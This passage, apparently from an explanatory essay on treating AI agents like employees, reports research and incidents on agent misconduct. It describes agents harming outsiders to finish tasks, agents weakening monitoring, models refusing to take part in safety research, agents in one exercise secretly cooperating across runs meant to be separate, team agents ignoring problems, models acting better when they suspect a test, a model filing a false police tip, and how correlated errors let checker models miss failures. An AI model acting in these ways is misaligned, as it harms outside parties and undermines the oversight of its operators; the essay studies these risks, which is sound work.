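Most of these agents harmed outsiders while trying to finish their assigned tasks. They were more like a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his quota than like Leeson, who betrayed his employer. The agents that weakened monitoring were closer to an insider threat, because they undermined their own company's defences. In both cases, removing greed and resentment does not help much if the trouble comes from persistence, which also makes agents useful.

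According to The Next Web, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, advised companies in October 2026 to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider, who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. Microsoft sells AI agents, so he has no interest in exaggerating the danger. His worry about someone else taking control fits Anthropic's espionage scenario, in which models sent out blueprints without any proof of who was asking for them. Being able to stop a model only helps once somebody has noticed the problem. AISI's staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active for about three days by then.

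There is also evidence against general disloyalty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in the research, so an employer who replaces staff with agents may still face refusals.

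### Whether agents get tired

A model does not need sleep, and if it starts each letter afresh, the thousandth letter of the day should be no worse than the first. A long task is different because the agent works from a growing record of what it has already done. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists losing track of the task over longer contexts as one way that language models' unreliability differs from people's.

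An agent can fail at long tasks without anything like fatigue, because more steps mean more chances of an error. With a constant 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. Fatigue would raise the chance of an error at each step as the work goes on.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord examined measurements of how long a software task AI agents can complete, and found that a constant risk of failure per minute of work explained them fairly well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper by Sinha and colleagues from the same year, found something closer to fatigue. Models became less accurate per step over a long task, even when they were given the plan and the knowledge and only had to carry it out. One reason was that models made more mistakes when their own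 earlier mistakes were in the record, which is not usually why tired people make more errors. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

Conversations can cause a similar decline. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions were spread out.

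These results all come from models from 2025 or earlier, and agents' ability to manage longer tasks has grown quickly since. Reid and colleagues note that most of the measurements concern software, where a program can check the work and errors show up early. They think agents struggle most in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can verify the result, and in long-term planning, where an early mistake affects everything after it. An employer can also replace a confused agent at any time with a fresh copy, which then depends on whatever notes it inherits, much like Bainbridge's plant operators at the start of a shift.

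### Agents in teams

Human organisations deal with individual mistakes partly by having colleagues check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why a team of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, they traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored or deflected problems. This resembles the shirking that Scott Sagan feared when several guards are on watch.

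This failure is surprising in software, since an agent has no life outside work to save its energy for. The agent may have picked up the pattern from human writing, or it may read its share of the instructions narrowly. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

Those remedies need somebody with authority over the whole team. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that belong to one organisation from agents of different companies that interact, where no single company can change how all of them behave. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both overlook the same problem, neither company can appoint a safety lead over both agents.

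Agents can also cooperate when their operators expect them to work separately. The runs in the AISI exercise were supposed to be separate, but one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse. Later agents found and used them.

### Whether a second model is a second opinion

An employer who distrusts one AI agent could have another check its work. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with ordinary software in 1986. Engineers at the time hoped to make critical systems safe by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, that output would almost never be wrong.

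Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence decision from the same specification. They ran every program on the same million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

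Students who had not copied from one another went wrong in the same places because some inputs were harder than others, for example when several points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that these programs failed independently, but they did not reject the use of several versions. In a later analysis, groups of three programs that decided by majority failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs did. The extra versions were still useful, though the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

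Language models have more in common than those students did, because their makers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. A manager who checked only the cases where the models disagreed would therefore miss 60 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

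Larger and more accurate models made errors that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies, which fits the trading experiment by Ross and colleagues. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached much the same conclusion, and also found that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. This is a problem for employers, because the best model available to check an agent's work is also the one most likely to make the same mistakes as the best available agent.

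Better models make fewer errors, so a pair of strong models can still let through fewer mistakes than a pair of weak ones. The checker can also be a conventional program or a person. A program that rejects any payment above a limit will not share a language model's misreading of an invoice, and neither will most accountants, although human supervisors tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

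### What an employer can do only with a model

Anthropic ran each of 16 models through the same scenario, designed to tempt it into misconduct, 100 times with no memory of earlier attempts. This let it measure how the rate of misconduct changed when it altered a single sentence of the prompt. A bank could not run this test on a trader, who would remember the earlier attempts. Testers can also look for problems before giving a model any access to real systems.

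Repeated testing also makes improvement visible. In AISI's replay of its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear in real work. But a developer that finds a genuine correction can apply it to every copy in one release, which no employer has been able to do with its whole staff.

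Agents leave far more records than any employee does. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. No employer could search its staff's past conduct nearly as thoroughly. But Claude was reviewing Claude's own conduct, so it would have missed any incidents hidden by a blind spot it shared with the agents, though it is some reassurance that it found all four known incidents.

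A record is useful only if somebody reads it in time. In July 2026, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage. According to Fortune and The Business Times, detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".
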